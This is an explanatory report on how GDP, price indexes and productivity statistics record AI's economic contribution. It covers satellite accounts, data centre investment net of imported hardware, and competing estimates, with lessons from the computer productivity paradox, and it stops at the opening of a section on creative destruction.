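# Measuring the Economic Contribution of AI When It Is Spread Out, Built Into Other Products and Not Recorded Separately

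## How do GDP and productivity statistics work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to an economy largely through other products. For example, a bank buys fraud-detection software that contains a machine-learning model, and an office worker drafts letters with a free chatbot. Official statistics count the bank's purchase as software, but they capture the chatbot's help only if it changes something else that statisticians count. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the US national accounts have no line for AI. Highfill and Samuels work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles gross domestic product (GDP).

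Anyone who wants to know what AI adds has to infer it from figures designed for other purposes, chiefly GDP, price indexes and productivity. Those figures may miss part of the effect or record it in the wrong place. It is also possible that they are roughly right and the effect is small so far. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the figures work.

### Two routes to the same total

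GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. A tyre is a final product if a driver buys it for her own car, but an intermediate input if a carmaker buys it. Intermediate inputs are goods and services that one producer buys from another and uses up in making something else. If statisticians added up every sale, they would count the carmaker's tyres twice, first when the tyre plant sells them and again in the price of the car, and they would count the rubber three times. With this duplication included, the output of all US industries in 2012 was $29.2 trillion according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

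Statisticians can avoid double counting by adding up only what final users spend: household consumption, business investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. They can also subtract each producer's intermediate inputs from its output and add up the results, known as value added. The two totals agree because every sale between firms is added in the seller's output and subtracted in the buyer's inputs, so it cancels out.

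*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives an example with two firms. An AI provider rents a code generator to a software firm for $25. The software firm uses the tool to write a custom program and sells the program for $100 to a customer who will use it for years.

| Dollars | AI provider | Software firm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
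| Output | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Intermediate inputs | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| **Value added** | **25** | **75** | **100** |
| of which employees' pay | 20 | 55 | 75 |
| of which operating surplus | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Final spending is the $100 that the customer pays, which counts as investment. Value added is $25 + $75, also $100. The third method adds the incomes in the bottom two rows, $75 of pay and $25 of surplus (roughly, profit before depreciation), and gives the same total. For a whole country, the spending and income totals never match exactly because they come from different source data. BEA publishes the gap as a "statistical discrepancy".

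The $25 in the table is what the AI tool cost, and Highfill and colleagues warn against treating it as the value of AI. Suppose the code generator saves the software firm $10 of paid programming time. Pay falls from $55 to $45, surplus rises from $20 to $30, and value added stays at $75. GDP also stays at $100, at least until the programmers use the freed hours to produce something else. The gain is included in the firm's surplus, but the accounts don't separate it from gains due to good management or a lucky contract.

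GDP also depends on how the purchase is classified. The example assumes a three-month licence, which counts as an intermediate input. If the firm had bought a tool that lasted for years, the $25 would count as investment and GDP would be $125.

GDP measures production, not welfare. It excludes housework, do-it-yourself projects and care for family members, though it does include some things that nobody pays for, chiefly the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. If someone replaces a paid tax adviser with a free chatbot and gets an equally good result, recorded spending falls even though that person is no worse off. Simon Kuznets, who produced the early US estimates of national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in IPSP, 2026). *Chapter 1* of the United Nations' 2025 System of National Accounts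 likewise notes that compilers routinely advise that GDP is limited as a guide to well-being. GDP therefore excludes some of AI's benefits by design rather than by mistake.

### Taking price changes out

If the software firm's rivals also adopt the code generator, competition could push the price of the same program from $100 to $80. Customers would get what they got before, but final spending on it would fall by a fifth.

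Nominal output is spending in current money. To get real output, the quantity produced, statisticians divide nominal output by a price index, called a deflator when used this way. Suppose custom software firms cut their prices by 20 percent, so that spending on the same quantity of software falls from $100 to $80. If the price index also falls by 20 percent, real output is $80 divided by 0.8, or $100, which is correctly unchanged. If the index doesn't fall, real output appears to shrink even though only prices have changed.

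Statisticians apply the same procedure on a larger scale in the national accounts. For packaged software, as Highfill and colleagues describe it, BEA starts from firms' receipts in the Economic Census and deflates them with an index based on producer prices for software publishing, adjusted for changes in quality. BEA makes this adjustment because, as a general rule, it treats better quality as more quantity. A program that does twice as much for the same money should, in principle, be recorded as a fall in price and a rise in real output. Statisticians must also decide what counts as "twice as much", which is hard.

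Errors in the deflator pass into real growth with the opposite sign. Take nominal growth of 5 percent and true price growth of 2 percent, which a faulty index puts at 3 percent:

1.05 ÷ 1.02 = 1.029, but 1.05 ÷ 1.03 = 1.019

If the price index for the whole of GDP overstates inflation by one point, measured real growth is about one point too low, for example 1.9 percent instead of 2.9. An index that understates inflation makes real growth look too high. An error in the price index for a single product has a smaller effect, in proportion to the product's share of spending. If the product makes up 2 percent of final spending, a one-point error shifts GDP growth by only about 0.02 points. This weighting is often central to arguments about mismeasured AI, because even a very large price error for one product may have little effect on total growth.

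### Output per hour

Productivity figures come from another US agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked, so productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. Hours worked include coffee breaks and machine downtime but exclude paid holidays.

Real output is the numerator of productivity, so if the deflator overstates price growth by one percentage point across all the output covered, productivity growth is understated by about one point.

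The headline productivity figure also excludes part of the economy. Statisticians have few market prices for the output of government, households and the nonprofit institutions that serve households, so they estimate it mainly from staff pay. Output measured this way moves with labour input and can show little or no productivity growth, so BLS excludes these activities from its business-sector measures. An AI system that lets a tax office clear its backlog with fewer clerks therefore does not directly affect the headline figure. The office's recorded output in GDP may even fall along with its payroll.

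Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate. In the third quarter of 2026, US labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This is the growth that would result if the quarter's increase of about 0.9 percent were repeated for a full year. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Both figures are official, so someone looking for an AI boom could cite the first and a sceptic the second.

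### Growth accounting and what is left over

Output per hour can rise because technology improves, but also for other reasons, such as firms buying more machines. Growth accounting tries to separate these causes. Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957 with a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital and L is labour. A stands for the state of technology, so when A rises, the same capital and labour produce more.

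Nobody can observe A, so Solow calculated how much of the growth in output the growth in inputs would explain and assigned the rest to A. This calculation needs a weight for each input, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. If markets are competitive, so that each input earns the value of what it adds, and if doubling all inputs doubles output, the weight equals the input's share of total cost, which statisticians can calculate.

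For an industry, which also buys from other industries, the equation is:

**output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + (intermediate share × intermediate input growth) + TFP growth**

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that measured growth in inputs does not explain. For the whole business sector, output means value added, which already excludes intermediate inputs, so the calculation has no term for them.

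In a made-up example, an industry's output grows by 4 percent. Capital makes up 20 percent of its costs and grows by 3 percent, labour makes up 40 percent and grows by 1 percent, and intermediate inputs make up the other 40 percent and grow by 2 percent. The inputs account for 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8 percentage points of output growth, and the remaining 2.2 points are TFP growth.

This procedure doesn't measure technology directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also calls TFP "the residual", because it absorbs any errors in the other terms. If the industry's staff start using a free AI tool, no recorded input grows, so any extra output the tool makes possible is counted in the 2.2 points of TFP growth. If AI instead improves the industry's product and the price index doesn't capture the improvement, recorded output might grow by 3 percent when the true figure is 4, and measured TFP growth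 would be 1.2 points instead of 2.2. Measured TFP growth is therefore too high when a fast-growing input goes unrecorded, and too low when fast-growing output does. Highfill and Samuels make the same point about AI in the US industry accounts, where unmeasured or badly measured outputs and inputs affect each industry's TFP.

Even the recorded inputs are partly estimates. Most firms own their capital and pay no rent on it, so BLS estimates what the rent would be. It builds the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting wear, using assumptions about how long each kind of asset lasts. An asset not recorded as investment, such as a model that a firm trained and booked as a running cost, is missing from that stock. TFP growth also includes economies of scale, better management and the movement of resources between firms, so a high or low figure is only weak evidence of whether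 AI is at work.

Rearranging the equation connects the two productivity measures. Labour productivity growth is approximately TFP growth, plus capital's share times the growth of capital per hour worked, plus labour's share times the improvement in the skills and experience of the workforce. Economists call the middle term capital deepening. If a company installs a large stock of AI servers and its output per hour rises only as much as that amount of capital would normally yield, AI has raised labour productivity but not TFP. Studies that look for AI's effect only in TFP would miss this gain.

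### Diffuse, embedded, unattributed

People who complain that AI's contribution is invisible in the statistics may mean any of three problems. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a single product can raise all three.

Gains are *diffuse* when they come in small amounts in many industries. Productivity statistics cannot detect such gains. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 0.2 percent a year in every industry. GDP then includes the full gain, but no industry stands out in the industry tables, and the gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation in the national series. The two US figures for the third quarter of 2026 differ by 1.5 points, more than seven times the gain.

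AI is *embedded* when it reaches the user as part of another product and has no price of its own. The missing price can distort the price index and every real quantity that depends on it, so embedded gains, unlike diffuse ones, can make real GDP itself wrong. For example, when an accounting package gains an AI assistant and its subscription goes up by 5 percent, statisticians have to judge how much of the increase is inflation and how much pays for a better product, without observing a price for the assistant. They will understate real output if they allow too little for the improvement and overstate it if they allow too much.

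A contribution is *unattributed* when the statistics record it, but not as AI. GDP is then correct, but the tables that divide it by product and industry don't show AI's contribution separately. In the earlier example, the accounts include the $25 code generator among other software and computer services, and the $10 it saved in the surplus of the firm that used it. New categories could show the $25 separately. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) is exploring a thematic account for AI production, according to *BEA's Economic Accounts, Part 3* (2026). Such an account, also known as a satellite account, regroups existing data around one subject and leaves headline GDP unchanged. An account of AI production would still not isolate the $10, because that gain belongs to a firm that only uses AI.

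## Where does AI appear in GDP, and how much of it can be seen?

The US accounts have no line for AI, but they include most of what AI companies sell. BEA builds its industry figures from supply and use tables, which list thousands of products with the industries that make them and the buyers that use them. The tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they have no product category for AI alone. Highfill and colleagues suggest looking for AI in four places: chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and research and development (R&D). All four also include much that is unrelated to AI.

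How an AI service enters GDP depends on who buys it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives examples. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription is household consumption. If OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's computers and books the cost as R&D, the spending is investment. The US defence department's use of Microsoft's cloud is government spending, and a foreign firm's use of a US data centre is an export. These are final uses, so they add to GDP directly. But when a carmaker buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff, the subscriptions are an intermediate input, and GDP includes them only through the price of the cars.

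### A separate account for AI

A satellite account would try to separate AI from these mixed categories. Highfill and colleagues describe how BEA could build one. It would choose the product categories that contain AI, estimate how much of each is AI, and then use the supply and use tables to work out which industries produced it and what they added to GDP, employment and pay. BEA has built such accounts for other subjects, and found that the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0 percent. Such accounts can overlap, since AI software would belong to both an AI account and a digital one.

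Estimating the AI share of each category is hard. Official trade data mix AI chips with other chips. Chip designers such as Nvidia publish their revenue, but their filings may not separate US production from foreign production. For software, BEA could count data scientists and similar staff, but they also do other work, so the count would give an upper limit at best. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI in its R&D survey in 2019, and 2,590 reported spending on it. The foundation has not asked consistently since.

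BEA also has to decide which activities count as AI production, and a wider boundary makes the AI economy look larger. Highfill and colleagues left open whether data centre construction belongs in the account. Their later summary, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026), also leaves this open and warns that new government data collections would take many years. In June, BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy "this year". He seems to favour a wide boundary, since his list of AI production activities includes data centre construction and energy use.

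Satellite accounts also need funding, usually from Congress or another agency, and they can go out of date. The digital economy account on BEA's *Digital Economy* page dates from December 2023 and covers 2017 to 2022, so it ends around the time ChatGPT was released.

### One tool, four ways to get it

Suppose an insurer automates part of its claims handling with AI. The cases below differ only in how the insurer obtains the tool. The effects described are first-round, before the insurer changes its staffing, prices or output.

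**The insurer buys the tool.** It pays a US software company $100 for a custom program it will use for several years. BEA records $100 of software investment, and GDP rises by $100.

**The insurer builds the tool.** Its existing staff spend $50 worth of effort developing the AI and another $50 turning it into a working application. Nobody sells anything, so BEA has to estimate the value. In a similar example, Highfill and colleagues record $50 of investment in R&D and $50 in own-account software, which a firm makes for its own use. GDP again rises by $100. The increase appears in the insurer's operating surplus because the accounts now include a new asset but no new cost. BEA can record this investment only if it finds out about the work. It bases its R&D estimates mainly on National Science Foundation surveys, and if the insurer reports the effort as ordinary running costs, GDP will omit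 the $100.

**The tool is added to an office suite.** The insurer already pays $1,000 a year for the suite, and the supplier adds an AI assistant without raising the price. Spending doesn't change, so nominal GDP doesn't either. If statisticians adjust for quality and value the assistant at $100, they record a price drop of about 9 percent, and the insurer's real software purchases rise from $1,000 to $1,100.

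Even this adjustment may not change real GDP. If the insurer rents the suite by the month, the suite is an intermediate input. The supplier's real output then rises by $100, but so do the insurer's real inputs, and the two cancel out. The adjustment makes the software industry look more productive and the insurer less so. Real GDP rises by $100 only if the suite counts as investment, for instance if the insurer bought a licence that lasts for years.

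**When the insurer uses a free tool**, there is no purchase to record, so GDP does not change. BEA's *Research Spotlights* acknowledges that free services are "not consistently recorded" in either GDP or the productivity accounts. The provider's purchases of servers count as investment, but nothing in the accounts links those servers to the insurer.

| How the insurer gets the tool | Entry in the accounts | Nominal GDP | Real GDP |
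|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it for $100 | Investment in software | +$100 | +$100 |
| Builds it for $100 | Investment in R&D and own-account software | +$100 | +$100 |
| Receives it in an office suite at an unchanged price | No new spending, but a lower price index if statisticians adjust for quality | No change | No change if the suite is an intermediate input, +$100 if it is an investment |
| Uses a free tool | None | No change | No change |

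An AI satellite account could record the $100 in the first two rows, but the tool may save the claims department the same number of hours in all four. So recorded AI investment can fall while AI use stays the same or grows. For example, if insurers stopped commissioning custom programs because their office software had begun to do the job, software investment would drop but claims would take no longer to settle.

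### A new process behind familiar entries

*Input-output tables*, which show what each industry buys from the others, can miss changes in how production is organised, even when every purchase has a price. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, illustrate this with the steam engine. Had such tables existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown industry buying more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not that production had moved from homes and small workshops into factories. Seeing that move would have required counting new factories and urban textile workers.

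The insurer is in a similar position. It buys software and sells policies both before and after it adopts AI. Suppose a model now makes most of the routine decisions on claims, and a handful of staff check them, where fifty people once did the work. The insurer's accounts show slightly more spending on software and a smaller wage bill, but they would look much the same if it had installed ordinary workflow software without AI.

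Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to start by collecting data on the AI services that firms buy, which existing surveys lump together with other software. The 2025 System of National Accounts makes AI a distinct type of software, but classifying it separately doesn't show how an industry has reorganised its work. Most of the gains from such reorganisation are still recorded in the statistics, but they aren't attributed to AI. If an insurer reorganises and settles more claims with the same staff, or cuts its premiums, the effect eventually appears in the figures for output and prices.

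### Which country produced it?

AI services also cross borders easily, which affects each country's GDP. Suppose a German insurer pays $100 to use an American company's model, and the company's Irish subsidiary answers the queries from a data centre in Ireland. National accounts assign output to the country where the producer is resident, so Ireland records the sale. The US share depends on what the subsidiary pays its parent for using the model. If it pays $50, US exports and US GDP include $50. If the group sets the payment at $10 instead, US GDP is $40 lower and Irish GDP is $40 higher, even though the staff and servers are in the same places.

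Companies have some freedom in setting these internal prices, and differences in tax rates give them a reason to use it. Carpinelli and colleagues report that about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, but could not tell how this translates into revenues and profits reported there. US exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11 percent more than a year earlier. That figure combines AI with web hosting and other conventional services.

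Hardware raises the same problem. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and firms in Asia, Mexico and elsewhere assemble many of the servers. The income from the design work belongs in US GDP, so if the records of exported services miss part of it, measured US GDP is too low.

### How imported chips cancel out

AI appears most clearly in GDP as investment in data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Rubinton and Patro (2026) likewise say that AI already affects GDP through the investment boom, whatever effect it may later have on productivity.

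BEA has made this spending somewhat easier to see. BEA (2025) announced that its September 2025 annual update would introduce data on business investment in data centres. For the September 2026 update, BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists no change aimed at AI or data centres. It does include a new price index for consumer software and accessories, which adds producer prices for games and hosting services to the consumer price index used previously. The new index may improve the figures for real consumer spending, but it does not separate AI from other software.

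To find out how much data centre spending adds to GDP, one has to deal with imports. GDP includes all investment, wherever the equipment comes from, and then subtracts all imports. Take a typical rack of AI servers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that installing one in a US data centre costs about $4.5 million: $3 million for the rack itself, about $1.4 million for the building, power supply, cooling and so on, and $0.12 million for land. Land is not something that anybody produces, so GDP leaves it out. If the rack comes from Mexico and everything else is domestic, the entries are:

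**+ $4.4 million of investment − $3 million of imports = + $1.4 million of GDP**

When Carpinelli and colleagues call imports "a drag" on US GDP, they mean in accounting terms. Subtracting the import only removes $3 million that the investment figure included but Americans did not produce, so buying the rack doesn't reduce American production.

A *gross* contribution to growth counts the whole increase in investment, while a *net* contribution first subtracts the increase in imported equipment. The gross figure reasonably measures how much American companies are spending, but it overstates how much that spending adds to American production, and for AI hardware the overstatement is large.

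### Why the estimates differ

In 2025 the gross figures supported a popular view that AI was sustaining US economic growth. Carpinelli and colleagues quote a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI-related capital spending had contributed 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth. They also quote the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the growth in demand in the first half of the year. That share was high partly because overall growth was weak. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent, so an item that contributed one percentage point would account for more than half of the growth.

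When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports, the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters.

These net figures may overstate AI's contribution because they cover all technology investment, including accounting software and office laptops. But the first-quarter figure may be too low. Imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annual rate of 236 percent that quarter, compared with 104 percent for investment in computers, and some importers were probably stocking up ahead of new tariffs. Imported equipment still in a warehouse counts as inventory, not technology investment, so subtracting it from technology investment makes the net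 contribution look too small.

Goldman Sachs economists concluded that official GDP was missing most of AI's contribution. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*, they started with the revenues of companies that supply AI infrastructure, then removed the effects of higher prices, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. This left $160 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP, since 2022. They estimated that official GDP included $45 billion of it, which would leave $115 billion missing.

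Their explanation, as Lichtenberg reports it, is that BEA treats products such as semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which count only when someone buys the final product, such as a laptop. That rule alone can't explain a missing $115 billion, because the price of the laptop includes the chip, and a server that a cloud company buys counts as investment and is therefore a final product. For the money to be missing, something must have gone wrong in applying the rule. Carpinelli and colleagues mention two ways this could happen. Statisticians may have misclassified some AI servers as intermediate inputs, or they may have failed to record some of the income that US firms earn on hardware made abroad. Both are plausible, but neither comes with a dollar figure, so the $115 billion is better read as a discrepancy between two methods than as a measured error in GDP.

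Furman returned to the subject in November 2026, this time with a simulation. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual investment was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. Under these assumptions, the extra investment raised GDP by about 0.3 percent.

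Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer, since a quarter of 1.3 percent is 0.33 percent. The model also includes knock-on effects. Extra demand raises incomes and spending, but it also leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. These effects seem roughly to offset each other, so the assumed import share matters much more. Furman notes that, based on trade data, the share could be higher than 75 percent, and at 90 percent the direct effect would be only 0.13 percent of GDP. When he adds the rise in the stock market that accompanied the buildout, the total effect doubles to about 0.6 percent. Much of the increase comes from spending outside the AI industry by people whose shares have gone up.

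| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues, gross | All technology investment | First quarter of 2025 | More than 1 point of annualised growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, net | The same, minus technology imports | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points of annualised growth |
| Goldman Sachs, official GDP | AI's contribution as recorded in GDP | 2022 to 2025 | GDP 0.2 percent higher |
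| Goldman Sachs, "true GDP" | Adjusted revenues from AI infrastructure | 2022 to 2025 | GDP 0.7 percent higher |
| Furman, buildout only | Data centre investment above trend, with knock-on effects | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | GDP 0.3 percent higher |
| Furman, with the stock market | The same, plus the effect of higher share prices | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | GDP 0.6 percent higher |

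The first two rows give growth rates and the others give levels, so the 0.3 in the second row is not comparable with the 0.3 in the fifth. A contribution of 0.3 points at an annual rate, lasting one quarter, raises the level of GDP by less than 0.1 percent. Together, the three net figures from Carpinelli and colleagues imply a rise of just under 0.3 percent in nine months. Furman gets a similar total over more than two years because he counts only above-trend spending on data centres. Goldman's 0.2 percent for official GDP is also consistent with these estimates, since it stops in 2025, before much of the buildout. The 0.7 percent is the outlier and depends on the disputed claim about missing output.

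### Spending on AI is not the gain from using it

None of these estimates measures what AI does for the people and firms that use it. When the insurer buys its $100 program, GDP rises by $100 whether the program saves thousands of hours or is useless. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI and describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

Data centres also add to GDP once they are running, because their owners sell computing and AI services. Carpinelli and colleagues expect this contribution to become about as large as the investment. At list prices in October 2025, cloud companies charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a rack that cost $4.5 million to install, which implies that a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. The revenue raises GDP directly only if most of it comes from final users. Services sold to ordinary US businesses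 raise GDP only if those businesses produce more with them. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most of the revenue comes from final users, because other firms had only begun to adopt AI, but they found no data on how sales divide between the two groups.

Because GDP is a gross measure, it also takes no account of how fast equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. A server that is obsolete after a few years adds as much to GDP when someone buys it as a machine of the same price that lasts twenty years. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect data centres to add much less to net income, which deducts the cost of replacing old equipment, than to gross income.

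In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the gains from using it appear to have added little to aggregate productivity growth so far. They attribute most of the recent pickup in US productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

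## What did the computer productivity paradox teach about mismeasurement?

Economists have argued twice since the 1980s over whether productivity statistics were missing the gains from a new technology, first computers and then the internet and smartphones. Both times they eventually had enough data to test the claim.

### Solow's remark and what resolved it

In 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who introduced growth accounting, remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American firms were spending heavily on computers, yet output per hour was growing slowly. The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox.

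Firms did not yet own many computers, which partly explains the paradox. In growth accounting, if computers earn 1 percent of all income and their stock grows by 25 percent in a year, they add only 0.25 percentage points to output growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated that computer hardware contributed about that much to annual growth in 1974–95, when business output grew by around 3 percent a year. They had already concluded in 1994 that the apparent puzzle reflected unrealistic expectations.

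Real business investment in computers more than quadrupled after 1995, and output per hour grew by about 2¾ percent a year until the end of 1999, nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the 1-percentage-point speed-up in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the use of information technology (IT) and to efficiency gains in making computers.

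The statistics changed in the same years. Highfill and Samuels count three improvements among the things that resolved the paradox:

- In 1996 BEA introduced chain-type quantity measures, which compare neighbouring years at the prices of those years. Measures with fixed weights value all output at the prices of one base year. Computers bought long after the base year then enter at far more than they cost, which makes growth look too high, while for years before the base year the error runs the other way.
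- In 1999 BEA began to count software as investment, which raised GDP and added software to the capital stock.
- In the late 1990s BLS made wider use of hedonic prices for IT, which use regression to value a product's features, and added measures of IT capital to its productivity data.

These changes made the contribution of computers easier to see, but they do not explain why growth sped up. A new method can create a false speed-up if statisticians apply it only to recent years. The BLS data had this problem because improvements to the consumer price index reached back only to 1995. Oliner and Sichel found the 1-point speed-up after adjusting the earlier figures to match.

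By the early 2000s, according to Highfill and Samuels, economists broadly agreed that IT production had been the main source of total factor productivity (TFP) growth since the mid-1990s. IT production and IT investment together accounted for over a quarter of US economic growth. There was little evidence of spillovers, meaning gains to computer users beyond the normal return on the equipment. Kevin Stiroh found in 2002 that IT investment was associated with higher labour productivity but not with higher TFP.

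This consensus is more reliable on how much computing equipment firms accumulated than on what they earned from it. Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned the same net return as any other asset. For a personal computer in 1997, that meant a gross return of 68 percent a year: 4 percent net, 30 percent for depreciation and 34 percent for the fall in computer prices. Nobody observed firms earning 68 percent. If they earned less, the calculation overstated computers' contribution to growth. Growth accounting for AI servers, which also lose value quickly, has the same weakness.

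### Why a constant error cannot explain a slowdown

The productivity boom ended around 2004. Business output per hour grew 3.26 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.44 percent a year in 2004–14, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). Because smartphones, social networks and free online services spread in the same period, some economists suspected that the slowdown was partly an illusion.

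Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the statistics began to miss more growth at about the time measured growth fell. If they missed half a percentage point every year, true growth would have been 3.76 percent before 2004 and 1.94 percent afterwards, which is still a slowdown of 1.82 points. To explain all of it, the error would have to have increased by 1.82 points.

The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein believed that official figures had understated productivity growth over the past sixty years, perhaps substantially. He may have been right, but a long-standing error could help explain the slowdown only if it had also got worse.

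### How much output would have to be missing?

Byrne and colleagues calculate that US business output in 2015 would have been $3 trillion, or 24 percent, larger if output per hour had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) used a more cautious measure that covers the whole economy and estimated $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person. In the abstract of the published version, Syverson (2017) gives the figure as "$3 trillion or more".

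Syverson compared the $2.7 trillion with estimates of what internet users gain beyond what they pay. Most were less than $150 billion a year. The largest, which values time spent online at people's after-tax wage, was $842 billion of gains since 2004, less than a third of the missing output. Only gains added since 2004 can help explain the slowdown, because in 2004 people were already getting more from products than they paid for.

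Syverson also asked what the missing output would imply for the industries that make digital products. Even under his broad definition, which includes telecommunications and film, these industries made up only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. Their recorded real value added grew by 64 percent from 2004 to 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their value added would have grown by about 380 percent. (He writes 440 percent, which doesn't follow from his totals.) Output per worker would have had to rise by 363 percent over the same period.

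The missing gains could instead lie with the businesses that use digital products, so Syverson repeated the calculation with the industries' total sales, which include sales to other businesses. The missing output was still about four times the recorded increase in real sales.

### Did the errors grow when growth slowed?

Byrne and colleagues tested the timing by correcting the figures for both periods. They replaced official price indexes for computers and communications equipment with ones from outside research, made rougher adjustments for software and specialised equipment, and added intangible capital that the accounts leave out, such as training. They also adjusted for better internet access, online shopping, fracking and globalisation.

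| Growth in US business output per hour, points a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Corrections for equipment, software and intangibles | +0.49 | +0.18 | +0.31 |
| Other corrections | about −0.10 | about +0.10 | about −0.20 |
| **Corrected** | **about 3.65** | **about 1.72** | **about 1.93** |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more in 1995–2004 than in 2004–14, so they make the slowdown slightly worse. The official price index for computers fell too slowly by 8 points a year in the first period and by 12 points a year in the second. But production had moved abroad, and the share of computers and communications equipment in US business output dropped from 2.9 percent in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014, so the larger error had a smaller effect on growth.

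Globalisation caused an error in the opposite direction. When American firms switched to cheaper foreign suppliers, the import price index did not capture the saving. This made recorded imports too low and overstated output growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2004.

For TFP, errors in the price of equipment partly cancel out. Suppose the statistics understate investment growth by 2 points a year, investment is 20 percent of output, and capital earns 35 percent of income. Correcting the error adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points to output growth. In the long run it also makes the capital stock grow 2 points faster, which accounts for 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points of output growth. TFP growth is what remains, so it *falls* by 0.3 points. Byrne and colleagues give the general formula for a closed economy in steady growth:

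**change in TFP growth = (investment share − capital share) × missing investment growth**

The result is negative whenever capital's share of income exceeds investment's share of output, as it does in US data. The effect can be positive at first, because output responds before the capital stock catches up. For AI, finding a large error in server prices would therefore not by itself show that TFP growth had been understated.

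Productivity growth also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, including retail, wholesale and most of manufacturing. This is perhaps the strongest evidence that the slowdown was real. The economy's shift towards services explains almost none of the overall slowdown.

Syverson's timing test is less convincing. The idea was that firms paid workers to make products and then gave those products away, which would raise total recorded income above total recorded spending. Income did exceed spending on average after 2004, but the gap had opened in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income went to profits rather than wages. However, wages spent on a free product also reduce the firm's profit, so total income need not rise, and the gap is weak evidence about free products either way.

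### Did more digital countries slow down more?

If poorly measured digital products caused the slowdown, it should have been larger in countries that make or use more of them. Syverson compared annual productivity growth in 1995–2004 and 2005–14 across 30 countries. It fell in all of them except Spain, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

In the 25 countries with data, the size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband. It was also unrelated to digital industries' share of the economy, excluding Ireland, an outlier with twice the average share.

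This test covers so few countries that it could easily miss a modest effect. Going by Syverson's standard error, a country where the share of households with broadband was 20 percentage points higher could have slowed by about 0.3 points a year more, or 0.3 points less, than an otherwise similar country. The result is evidence against digital mismeasurement as the main cause of a slowdown four times that size, but it doesn't rule out a contribution.

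### Growth missed when products disappear

An error can also be large without growing much. When a better rival product drives an old one off the market, price statisticians often assume that the old product's price changed in line with those of surviving products. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) uses an example to show how this assumption leads them to understate growth.

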